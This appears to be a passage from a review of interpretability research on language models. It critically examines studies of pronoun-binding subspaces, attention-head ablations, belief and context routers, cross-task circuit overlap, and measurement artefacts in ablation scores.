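People almost never get this wrong, but adding the sentence about the customer lowers the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 83.2% to 51.2%.

Trinley and colleagues searched for a subspace for each mechanism with boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and the size of the subspace. They tried every second layer and kept the best. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, with the layer in brackets:

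| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (8) | 0.78 (8) | 0.74 (8) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 (12) | 0.78 (6) | 0.60 (2) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 (14) | 0.64 (16) | 0.67 (14) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 (10) | 0.72 (5) | 0.76 (10) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 (10) | 1.00 (10) | 0.90 (15) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 (14) | 0.76 (14) | 0.84 (7) |

By this measure, group binding dominates in OLMo-2-7B and stereotype in OLMo-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, while group binding and recency tie in the other three.

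The layers are less certain, so depth is weak evidence that the subspaces are separate. Trinley and colleagues treat differences in depth as a first sign of separation, and their main example is OLMo-2-7B, where the paper's text puts group binding at layer 8, recency at layer 6 and stereotype at layer 0. But their results table, reproduced above, puts them at layers 14, 16 and 14, and a later table puts recency at layer 0 and stereotype at layer 6. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three are at layer 8.

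The scores also need careful interpretation because, as Trinley and colleagues caution, they come from mixed data in which two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun. If the text calls the technician "he" and the stereotype is also "he", a swap that produces "he" counts as a success for both mechanisms, even if the model has only one of them. The researchers therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples each. In each dataset, two mechanisms agree on the pronoun for the source sentence, which isolates the third. The two that agree remain hard to tell apart. In OLMo-2-13B, for example, group binding and stereotype both scored 0.89 on the dataset where they agree.

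### Two subspaces rather than three

A transfer test is more informative. Trinley and colleagues froze the rotation learned for each mechanism and applied it to all three datasets. The recency rotation clearly behaved differently from the other two. On the dataset where group binding and stereotype agree, it scored highest in all six models. In Gemma-2-9B it reached 0.99, against 0.26 for group binding and 0.14 for stereotype. On the dataset where group binding and recency agree, the recency rotation scored lowest in all six models, with 0.00 in Gemma-2-9B. The rotations for group binding and stereotype mostly scored high or low on the same datasets.

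This supports two subspaces, one for recency and one for a pronoun tied to the occupation by either the text or a stereotype. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes three separable subspaces.

A subspace that can change the answer may have little influence on the answers the model normally gives. To estimate each mechanism's usual influence, Trinley and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the three to the models' pronoun probabilities. Removing group binding made no difference to the fit in OLMo-2-7B, the model in which group binding had dominated. Removing recency and stereotype together usually worsened the fit most. However, recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, while group binding has only one weight, so part of the contrast may come from the greater flexibility of the recency and stereotype terms.

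They report that the mixture accounts for 91–99.5% of behaviour. This figure measures the similarity between probability distributions, not the share of correct predictions, and it is lenient. If a model assigns 80% probability to "he" and 20% to "she", a mixture that assigns 50% to each still scores about 93%.

Trinley and colleagues connect these results to the copying heads. They suggest that group binding and stereotype use a concept route, which retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, while recency uses a token route. They looked for each route's heads by patching, then ablated those heads by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating 11 concept heads lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-7B, while ablating 11 random heads changed it by at most 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.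 The token route seems more spread out, since ablating 61 heads in OLMo-2-13B lowered accuracy only from 0.68 to 0.64.

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a single token head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which Trinley and colleagues take as evidence that the routes compete. That interpretation would make sense if recency had been giving the wrong answer, but in the example they print for this test, the technician's pronoun is also the latest one, so recency should already have helped. They also tested each set of heads only on its own kind of prompt, whereas a double dissociation would require ablating both sets on both kinds.

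### Heads that attend to the right place

Feucht and colleagues chose heads by causal effect and then looked at their attention. Many researchers do the reverse, choosing heads whose attention pattern suits the task. The copying results suggest that this is risky. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's causal score and its attention to the expected token was 0.63 for token copying and only 0.44 for concept copying.

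*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested the practice of selecting heads by where they attend. The tests covered four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. For each task, Xu ablated the heads selected this way and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

Selecting heads by their attention pattern sometimes found the right ones. In Pythia, ablating five heads that attend to the starting year lowered accuracy on the Greater-Than task by 69 points, while ablating random heads had no effect. But the same approach failed on a binding task, where the model reads which cities two people live in and must name one person's city. Ablating the five selected heads in Pythia raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. These heads attended to the right city, but almost as much to the wrong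 one, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt.

In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the right city lowered performance by 9 points, barely more than ablating random heads did, while ablating previous-token heads lowered it by 38. A search for task-specific attention would miss the previous-token heads, because they show no preference for the right city and perform a general function that induction heads also rely on.

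A large drop can also be misleading. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, ablating OLMo's five selected heads lowered the score by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 on average. The selected heads were all in the first layer, where almost any damage is serious.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same most important kind of head at a similar effect size. That is slightly too strong, because previous-token heads matter most on the binding task in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). Xu also examined only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences might not hold in another training run.

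Ablating one set of heads at a time can also hide a parallel route, as name completion in Pythia shows. Ablating the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, from 90.4% to about 97%, and Xu classes them as a mere correlate of the task. Ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy to about 57%. Ablating both sets lowered it to 37.6%, and the model then preferred the wrong name on average. So once the repeated-name heads are gone, ablating the correct-name heads lowers accuracy by about 20 points instead of raising it. The interaction between the two ablations is 90.4 − 97.4 − 57.4 + 37.6, or about −27 points.

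## Stored values and the step that selects among them

A prompt can contain more than one candidate answer. If Anna believes that a red cup is blue, the right colour depends on whether the question is about her belief or about the cup. A model might store both colours and select between them in a separate step, or it might mix storage and selection. Three groups tested this in 2026 with interchange interventions, so "separable" here means that one can change which value the model uses without changing the values themselves. Their control signals were ordinary words, unlike the optimised embeddings that Lu and colleagues installed in GPT-2.

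### One store for beliefs and facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". With DAS, they found a subspace at the colour word that controls the answer. For example, if its contents are replaced with those from a story in which Anna believes the cup is green, the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "green".

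They call this subspace a *value slot*, because it holds the colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. A subspace trained on one kind of question also changed the answers to the other kind, keeping 95% of its original effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. This is less surprising than the word "slot" suggests, because the state at the word "blue" has to distinguish "blue" from other colours, whoever believes it. In nearly every layer, a classifier could tell from the full state at the colour word, with 100% accuracy, whether the colour belonged to the belief or the fact, so this information is present at that word but outside the slot.

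The value in the slot can come from a belief that the text states or from one that the model must infer from what a character saw, as in "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben." Carol should think the cup is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of 200 stories. When they added a sentence about visibility to stories that stated the belief, the answer never changed. Only inferred beliefs depend on who saw what, but both kinds seem to use the same slot. In base models (those without instruction tuning), a subspace trained on either kind controlled the other with 74–97% of its usual effect. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 47%.

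Steele and colleagues rely on an earlier account of the inference itself. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct labels characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. When the model is asked a question, the last position first receives a pointer to the right drink and only later the drink itself, a mechanism they call a *lookback*. They tested this by copying the state at the last position from a story with the answer "tea" into one with the answer "coffee". After layer 56, the output became "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it became "beer", because "tea" was the first drink in its own story and "beer" was the first drink in the other. Copying the drink itself could only have produced "tea",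 so the state at those layers must contain a pointer.

If the text says that one character can see another, a further lookback brings in information about the observed character. Steele and colleagues showed that inferred beliefs depend on visibility, but they did not locate this lookback in their own models.

### A router that carries no colour

The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question. When the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, the model normally completes "The cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues took a few dimensions of the final state from a different context, such as "Tom believes the bowl is green", and inserted them at the last position of the question. The answer changed to "blue", the colour in Anna's belief, and not to "green", as it would have if these dimensions carried a colour. Inserting dimensions from a context about reality changed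 an answer about Anna's belief from "blue" to "red". Both swaps worked on all test items in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2, and the models never answered with the colour from the other context.

They call the subspace a *router*, and they found two of them, one for switching to belief and one for switching to reality. The two are nearly perpendicular, and using either in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. This suggests that the model doesn't have a single switch with two settings, because one subspace should then have worked in both directions.

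To check that the models normally use these subspaces, Steele and colleagues also removed each router from otherwise unchanged runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on beliefs and from 100% to 2.2% on facts, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

Another control failed. Inserting a belief signal into a question already about belief should change nothing, but in Qwen it disrupted some answers, so in that model at least, the swap apparently does something besides select a stored value. In Mistral, the learned subspace did hardly better on this control than a random one (0.667 against 0.633). Steele and colleagues suspect that the donor contexts push activations slightly outside their normal range.

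The account also applies only above a certain model size. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to infer beliefs reliably from visibility, while three with 7 billion succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. Four worked examples removed most of this difference, so the limit depends partly on prompting. The examples did not help the 3B model distinguish a stated belief from a conflicting fact. The researchers intervened on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Much larger models also solved the visibility task, but the researchers could not access their activations.

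### Testing a condition and choosing a word

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied a different kind of selection. Each prompt gives a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. The model has to test the condition and then map the result to a word.

To find out which of the two a state holds, they copied the entire state at the last position, one layer at a time, into a run with the standard rule and a number above 5, where the answer is "dog". They used three donor runs, two of which had the rule swapped so that numbers above 5 give "cat".

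| Donor | Donor's own answer | Result if the state holds the condition | Result if the state holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, 5 or less | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, 5 or less | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the results followed the condition at layers 20 to 22 and the word from layer 23 onwards. In the last row, both runs answer "dog" on their own, but copying the state at layer 22 almost always produced "cat". As with "beer" and "blue", neither run would have given this answer.

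The "cat" also shows where the mapping comes from. The donor's prompt had the swapped rule, and the patched run's whole state at the last position came from the donor, but the run still applied the rule in its own prompt. The model must therefore have read the mapping from earlier positions after layer 22. In Gemma-3-4B this seems to happen almost entirely in layer 23. In Qwen3-8B the transition is more gradual, with the condition clearest at layer 23 and the word dominant only from layer 30.

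Thavarasa and Sukumar ran the experiment on three models in six languages, and the test stage met their preset criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed at the layer their rule selected but passed at a nearby one. In Gemma-3-4B, a similar stage also appeared for other conditions, including whether a letter is a vowel.

### Why the learned router works for only one pair of words

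Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for a subspace that does the mapping, using a version of DAS. They trained it on the pair dog/cat in English and tested it on new prompts:

| Test | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Dog/cat in English, all three models | 1.00 |
| Dog/cat in Tamil or Chinese, Gemma-3-4B | 0.97–1.00 |
| Fox/owl in English, all three models | at most 0.013 |

The subspace seems to separate states that lead to "dog" from states that lead to "cat", which is a simpler explanation of the results than an abstract router. In the Tamil and Chinese prompts, the rule is translated but the words "dog" and "cat" stay in English, so the same direction still flips the answer. An abstract router would hold something like "use the word after 'otherwise'", and changing it should work for any two words, but moving along this direction does not make "fox" or "owl" the answer.

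This explanation fits the Gemma models better than Qwen3-8B. In the Gemma models, the learned subspace partly aligns with the direction along which the two answers differ, with a cosine of 0.15 to 0.39. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine is below 0.1, so the subspace is specific to its pair for some other reason.

A search trained on a single pair need not find a general router, because a direction specific to that pair already scores perfectly. To address this, Thavarasa and Sukumar trained one subspace on dog/cat and block/allow together in Gemma-3-4B. It flipped both pairs perfectly but still flipped fox/owl less than 1% of the time. It flipped flag/approve between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the size of the subspace. The flips on flag/approve may have occurred because these words resemble "block" and "allow".

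However, they may have searched in the wrong place. They trained the subspace at the layer where copied states begin to follow the answer word, after the mapping has happened. If attention reads the mapping directly from the rule, the last position may never hold the chosen branch separately from the chosen word. They did not test other positions or nonlinear codes, so an abstract router could still exist there. Their negative result rules out a portable linear router at the site they searched, for the pairs they tried. It also shows that a perfect interchange score is poor evidence for an abstract router, because all three models produced a perfect score without such a router.

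### Context against memory

In the third case, one of the candidates comes from training rather than the prompt. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims that conflict with what they learned in training, such as that grass is purple. The claims were worded with either high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt about 90% of the time with high authority and 14% with low authority.

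To find a direction for authority, they subtracted the average state for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts at the last position. They used only prompts whose claims were true, so the direction could not simply encode which side wins a conflict. They then took pairs of conflict prompts that differed only in authority and exchanged the coordinate along this direction:

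new state = old state + (donor's coordinate − old coordinate) × direction

They repeated the swap at eight layers and left the rest of each state alone. Let p(H) and p(L) be the rates at which the model follows high- and low-authority claims, and p(H←L) and p(L←H) the rates after each group receives the other's coordinates. The measure is

gap closure = [(p(L←H) − p(L)) + (p(H) − p(H←L))] / [p(H) − p(L)]

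A score of 0 means the swaps have no net effect. At 1, the model follows both kinds of claim equally often, and at 2, the two groups have completely exchanged their behaviour. Shih and colleagues describe scores of 0.30 to 0.68 on the colour task in three models as reproducing 30–68% of the effect of authority. This overstates the effect, because the score adds up two swaps, and each swap reproduces on average half as much, or 15–34%.

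They then built a second task about what objects are made of, with no answers in common with the colour task, and tried each task's directions on the other in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Questions | Directions learned on colours | Directions learned on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.736 | 0.214 |
| Materials | 0.085 | 0.574 |

On the material questions, the model followed 58.3% of high-authority claims and 2.4% of low-authority claims. A closure of 0.574 means that this difference falls from 56 points to about 24.

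As controls, Shih and colleagues tested random mixtures of real activations, chosen to be perpendicular to the learned direction, on the same prompts and layers. The strongest of eight controls closed 0.043 of the gap on the material questions, so the colour directions' 0.085 is barely distinguishable from it. The material directions did better on colour questions, where they beat the strongest control by 0.199. In both cases the exchanged coordinates came from the task under test, so unfamiliar values can't explain the poor transfer. The figure of 0.736 may be slightly inflated, since the colour questions used the same subjects (such as grass) from which the directions came. The material questions used new objects, and the material directions still did much better on them than the colour directions.

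Shih and colleagues got a very different result when they kept the directions learned on materials and inserted coordinates from colour prompts along them. This closed 0.684 of the gap on material questions, while a control that broke the link between the coordinates and authority closed only 0.077. But average coordinates worked as well as those from individual prompts, so apparently a coordinate only has to be high or low, and the two tasks may share little more than a similar scale.

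The authority direction doesn't account for the whole selecting step either. Adding a second direction at each layer roughly doubled the effect on new colour questions. But directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 random draws. The added directions affect the choice between context and memory but may have nothing to do with authority in particular.

### One router found imperfectly, or several?

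In all three cases, the selecting step occurs at the last position, mostly in the middle or later layers. It is less clear whether the same selecting mechanism serves many tasks.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide the most direct evidence for a general router in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it to others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on the original kind of context, its effect on the other kinds was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B.

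The transfer result calls for caution because the donors apparently had the same colour as the expected answer, so a subspace that only carried a colour would also seem to transfer. Steele and colleagues ran a control with mismatched colours for paintings versus reality, but report none for transfer between kinds of context. The result also comes from the three small models that failed to infer beliefs reliably from visibility.

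Other work also points to a general division. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) proposed that, across many tasks, models first process a request and then retrieve the answer from the context. Copying a state from the middle layers changed what the question asked for but not its subject. The method worked less well on simple copying tasks in large models, where both steps may happen at once. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that switches a model between answering from context and answering from memory. The model had been fine-tuned to follow instructions such as "Ignore the context", but the direction also worked in other models of the same family without that training. If these results reflect one router, the search method may explain the failures of transfer. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that a shared nonlinear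 representation could look like a different linear direction in each task.

On the other reading, models learn a separate selecting step for each kind of task. Even the paper on mental spaces contains evidence for this, since a router for "Alice used to believe" had no effect on "Alice believes", and vice versa, although both used the same value slot. Selection may not be a single mechanism even within one task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models retrieve an item from a list of pairs by its position, by the item paired with it and by a direct pointer to the item, and that the three effects add together. As the list grew, retrieval by position became worse for pairs in the middle.

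The two clearest failures of transfer both involved new answer words. The dog/cat subspace still worked after translation, and the authority directions still worked when the cue changed within the colour task, for instance from the wording of a claim to the credibility of its source, but neither transferred well to a different set of answers. The belief router still worked when "believes" was changed to "reckons", but Steele and colleagues trained and tested it only on colours. Their evidence that contexts have a common code beyond colour comes from reading activations, where a direction that distinguishes "in reality" from "in the movie" also did so for properties such as wealth and size.

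Reading information from a direction is much easier than controlling behaviour with it. Shih and colleagues could identify authority almost perfectly in questions about countries using a direction learned on US states, and in questions about states using one learned on countries, but swapping along these directions shifted the model's choices by at most 0.038. They swapped at only one layer at a time, so this failure is weaker evidence than the one between colours and materials. A more decisive test would apply a belief router learned on colours to stories about materials. Success would be evidence that the router selects beliefs whatever their content, while failure would suggest that it, too, depends on its answer words.

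## Circuits for grammar, facts and arithmetic

The authority directions that Shih and colleagues learned on colours had little effect on questions about materials. If a model's mechanisms are that specific, it may have many small mechanisms for grammar and arithmetic rather than a single one for each. Two studies published in 2026 tested this by finding a circuit for each of about ten tasks and comparing the circuits.

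### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Both studies treat a circuit as a set of edges, where an edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP layer to a later one. Their measure of *edge overlap* is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

It is 0 if the circuits share no edges and 1 if they are identical.

The cross-task faithfulness of circuit A on task B is the usual faithfulness formula applied to a prompt for task B, such as "The keys on the cabinet". All edges outside A carry signals from a corrupted prompt, here "The key on the cabinet". Both prompts are for task B, and only the list of edges comes from task A.

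The two measures can disagree. Suppose circuits A and B have 100 edges each and share 10, so their IoU is 10/190, or about 0.05. On task B, the full model scores 5 and the fully corrupted model scores 1. If the 10 shared edges are enough to raise the score from 1 to 4, and A's other edges make no difference, A's cross-task faithfulness on B is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Conversely, two circuits that share 90 of their 100 edges have an IoU of 90/110, or about 0.82, but A's faithfulness on B may be 0 if A lacks one edge that task B needs.

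IoU also depends on size. If a circuit lies entirely inside another that is four times as large, their IoU is only 0.25.

### Grammar against reasoning and facts

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle start from the distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meaning, while functional competence is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. On one influential view, the brain's language regions respond to both grammar and word meaning. If a model were organised the same way, its formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones.

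The five formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower") and forming plurals of invented words (one "trult", two "trults"). The five functional tasks were name completion, recalling which box holds which object, recalling the colours of objects, Greater-Than and naming a country's capital. Hanna and colleagues studied five pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated each edge's effect with EAP-IG, the gradient method that did well on InterpBench, and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the circuit for object colours contained 3.00%.

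| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlaps provide little evidence of a language network, because formal circuits overlap with one another only slightly more than with functional ones. The clearest groups are circuits for tasks with similar requirements. For example, name completion, boxes and object colours all involve keeping track of a situation, and their circuits had an average IoU of 0.27.

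An IoU of 0.11 is hard to interpret. It is well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the edges each would have an IoU of about 0.01. But even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital, which are almost the same task, had an IoU of only 0.43. A single task can also have several circuits, so two searches for the same ability might find circuits that don't overlap much either.

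Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP layers, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran between them. This shared part spans the whole depth of the network, not just an early stage that reads the input. Excluding it lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. Hanna and colleagues also added two tasks without sentences, bare arithmetic ("25 + 3 =") and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal ones, so the overlap doesn't arise simply because functional prompts are written in sentences.

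Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, divides the tasks more clearly than overlap does. The researchers consider it more informative because it gives more weight to important edges. Circuits performed better on tasks of their own kind, and when the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one group. The division was stronger when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges. However, a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the performance on another formal task, compared with at least 85% on its own. The published abstract therefore concludes that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, not all of which are necessary for every task.

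### Language against arithmetic

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) focuses on one functional ability and controls more carefully for wording. Four of its ten tasks use the same arithmetic expressions. In two, the model calculates the result of an expression written in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") or in words ("two times one plus three"). In the other two, it converts digits into words or words into digits without calculating anything. The circuit for calculating in digits should resemble the one for converting digits into words if vocabulary determines the circuit, and the one for calculating in words if the ability does.

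Two more tasks control for syntax by requiring the model to group the parts of an expression correctly. In one, the model must identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it must identify the head word of the lowest constituent in a short sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study". The remaining tasks are subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, category names and mathematical word problems, although the models solved at most 37% of the word problems.

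Kisako and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and in their main analysis kept the top 2.5% of edges for each task. Overlap was generally low, but relatively high between the two calculation tasks and between the two conversion tasks. Faithfulness scores support the same grouping. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for each calculation task worked about as well on the other task as that task's own circuit did. On calculating in words, the digit circuit scored 0.53 and the word circuit 0.57. On calculating in digits, the word circuit scored 0.61 and the digit circuit 0.60.

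When the instruction changed, transfer between circuits was mainly from spelling to calculation. The circuit for calculating in digits scored 0.40 on spelling out the same expressions, against 0.98 for the spelling circuit. But the spelling circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the calculation circuit's own score. Kisako and colleagues suspect that 2.5% of the edges is more than spelling requires, and that the spelling circuit therefore includes edges that serve other tasks. This transfer shrank when they instead kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

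The following scores, also from Qwen3-8B, help compare arithmetic with language. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task it was run on.

| Circuit | Calculation | Arithmetic parsing | Sentence parsing | Subject–verb | Pronoun | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation (digits) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Arithmetic parsing | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
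| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category | 0.29 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The calculation circuit is almost useless for the language tasks, which supports the conclusion that calculation and language have largely separate circuits. The evidence in the other direction is less clear, because the circuits for subject–verb agreement, pronouns and categories score 0.23 to 0.29 on calculation, or 38–48% of the calculation circuit's own score. These language circuits do about equally well on one another's tasks, with a median score of about 0.24. Language circuits transfer to calculation similarly in the other Qwen3 models and Llama. The transfer is small only in Gemma, where the language circuits score 0.02 to 0.09 on calculation, compared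 with 0.41 for the calculation circuit.

The circuits may transfer because some edges, perhaps those between MLP layers, help with almost any task. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much of the transfer comes from such edges, but Kisako and colleagues report no such control. Part of the transfer to arithmetic parsing also comes from their scoring only the first token of each answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". When they scored the full answer, the three language circuits did worse on this task.

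The two parsing tasks show no sign of a shared mechanism for syntax. Each parsing circuit scores below 0.2 on the other task, and the sentence-parsing circuit does worse on arithmetic parsing than circuits for tasks that involve no explicit parsing. The calculation and arithmetic-parsing circuits also perform poorly on each other's tasks, although a person would have to decide the order of operations before calculating. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may calculate in some other way, for instance with a collection of heuristics.

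### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found little overlap between circuits in almost all cases, and a clearer division in cross-task faithfulness. Neither found a unified language mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the category circuit's faithfulness was below 0.1 on both subject–verb agreement and pronouns.

The two studies differ in how strongly they claim that the circuits are separate. Kisako and colleagues describe language and arithmetic circuits as largely dissociated, while Hanna and colleagues find a dissociation only in cross-task faithfulness and describe the differences in the medians as small. Their scores aren't directly comparable, because Hanna and colleagues fixed the faithfulness and let the circuit size vary, whereas Kisako and colleagues mostly fixed the size, which left the calculation circuit with a faithfulness of only 0.60.

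A more direct test of separability would be to remove one circuit from an otherwise intact model and measure performance on the other tasks, which neither study did. A circuit that can't do arithmetic on its own may still contain a step that arithmetic depends on. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't imply independence, because a few shared edges may matter a great deal.

### String operations in a small model

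In pretrained models, nobody knows how much two circuits ought to share. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, therefore compared circuits for tasks with a known relationship. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on strings from a synthetic grammar, with the name of an operation in each prompt. Six of the ten operations change a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
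|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, gradient descent selected a small set of neuron activations that could reproduce the model's output when all the others were set to their averages. On four operations compiled with Tracr, this method recovered exactly the right neurons. The researchers could not check the trained model's circuits in the same way, because they knew what the model computes but not how. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations.

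Overlap again poorly predicted what a circuit could do. The reverse and swap circuits had the highest IoU of any pair in the table (0.42), but the reverse circuit got only 1% of swap prompts right. The repeat and copy circuits had an IoU of just 0.27, but the repeat circuit got 90% of copy prompts right. The copy circuit got none of the repeat prompts right, although one can repeat a string by copying it twice.

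Cross-task faithfulness can also mislead when two tasks have partly the same answer. Mondorf and colleagues measured it as the similarity between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's. On swap prompts, the copy circuit scored 0.64 averaged over all tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different answers. The circuit was apparently still copying, which is correct for everything except the two ends of the string.

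Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat and reverse combined | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
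| Swap and reverse combined | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |

Combining two circuits produced abilities that neither had alone, most clearly echo. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. But repeating and reversing a string would turn A B C D into D C B A D C B A, which is not echo. The full model could already echo, so the combined circuit may simply have included enough of the activations that echo requires. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would help test this.

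The combined repeat-and-reverse circuit contains everything in the reverse circuit but reverses only 10% of strings correctly. If the two mechanisms worked independently, adding one should not disable the other. However, part of this loss of accuracy may come from the procedure, because activations outside the combined circuit were set to their averages on the repeat task rather than the reverse task.

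### When two scores share a term

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) looked for a double dissociation between reading and writing in language models, like the one brain injuries can cause in people.

The first version of the test counted a model as reading correctly if it gave the right form of a word a higher probability than a wrong one, and as writing correctly if the right form was its most probable output. When answers are single tokens, a model that passes the writing test must also pass the reading test, because its most probable token is more probable than the wrong form. The test therefore can't show the half of a double dissociation in which a model writes correctly but fails to read correctly.

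A later version ablated one component at a time and measured the damage with graded scores. Let a be the log-probability of the correct token, b that of the wrong alternative, and c that of the model's most probable token. The reading score is a − b and the writing score is a − c. Both scores contain a, so anything that changes a moves them together. Four invented ablations show the effect:

| Ablation | Change in a | Change in b | Change in c | Change in a − b | Change in a − c |
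|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The changes in a, b and c are completely uncorrelated with one another, but the changes in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. In general, if the three changes are uncorrelated,

correlation = Var(a) / √[(Var(a) + Var(b)) × (Var(a) + Var(c))]

where Var is the variance of each change across ablations. If the changes in a are three times as large as those in b and c, the correlation is 9/10, without any shared mechanism for reading and writing.

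In the three models tested, damage to reading and damage to writing correlated at 0.22 to 0.48 after controlling for the overall severity of each ablation. Changes in *a*, a term shared by both measures, alone explained 96% of the variance in writing damage and 57% of the variance in reading damage. When Saldaña Ulloa removed this term algebraically, the correlation was 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. Removing it by regression left no detectable correlation.

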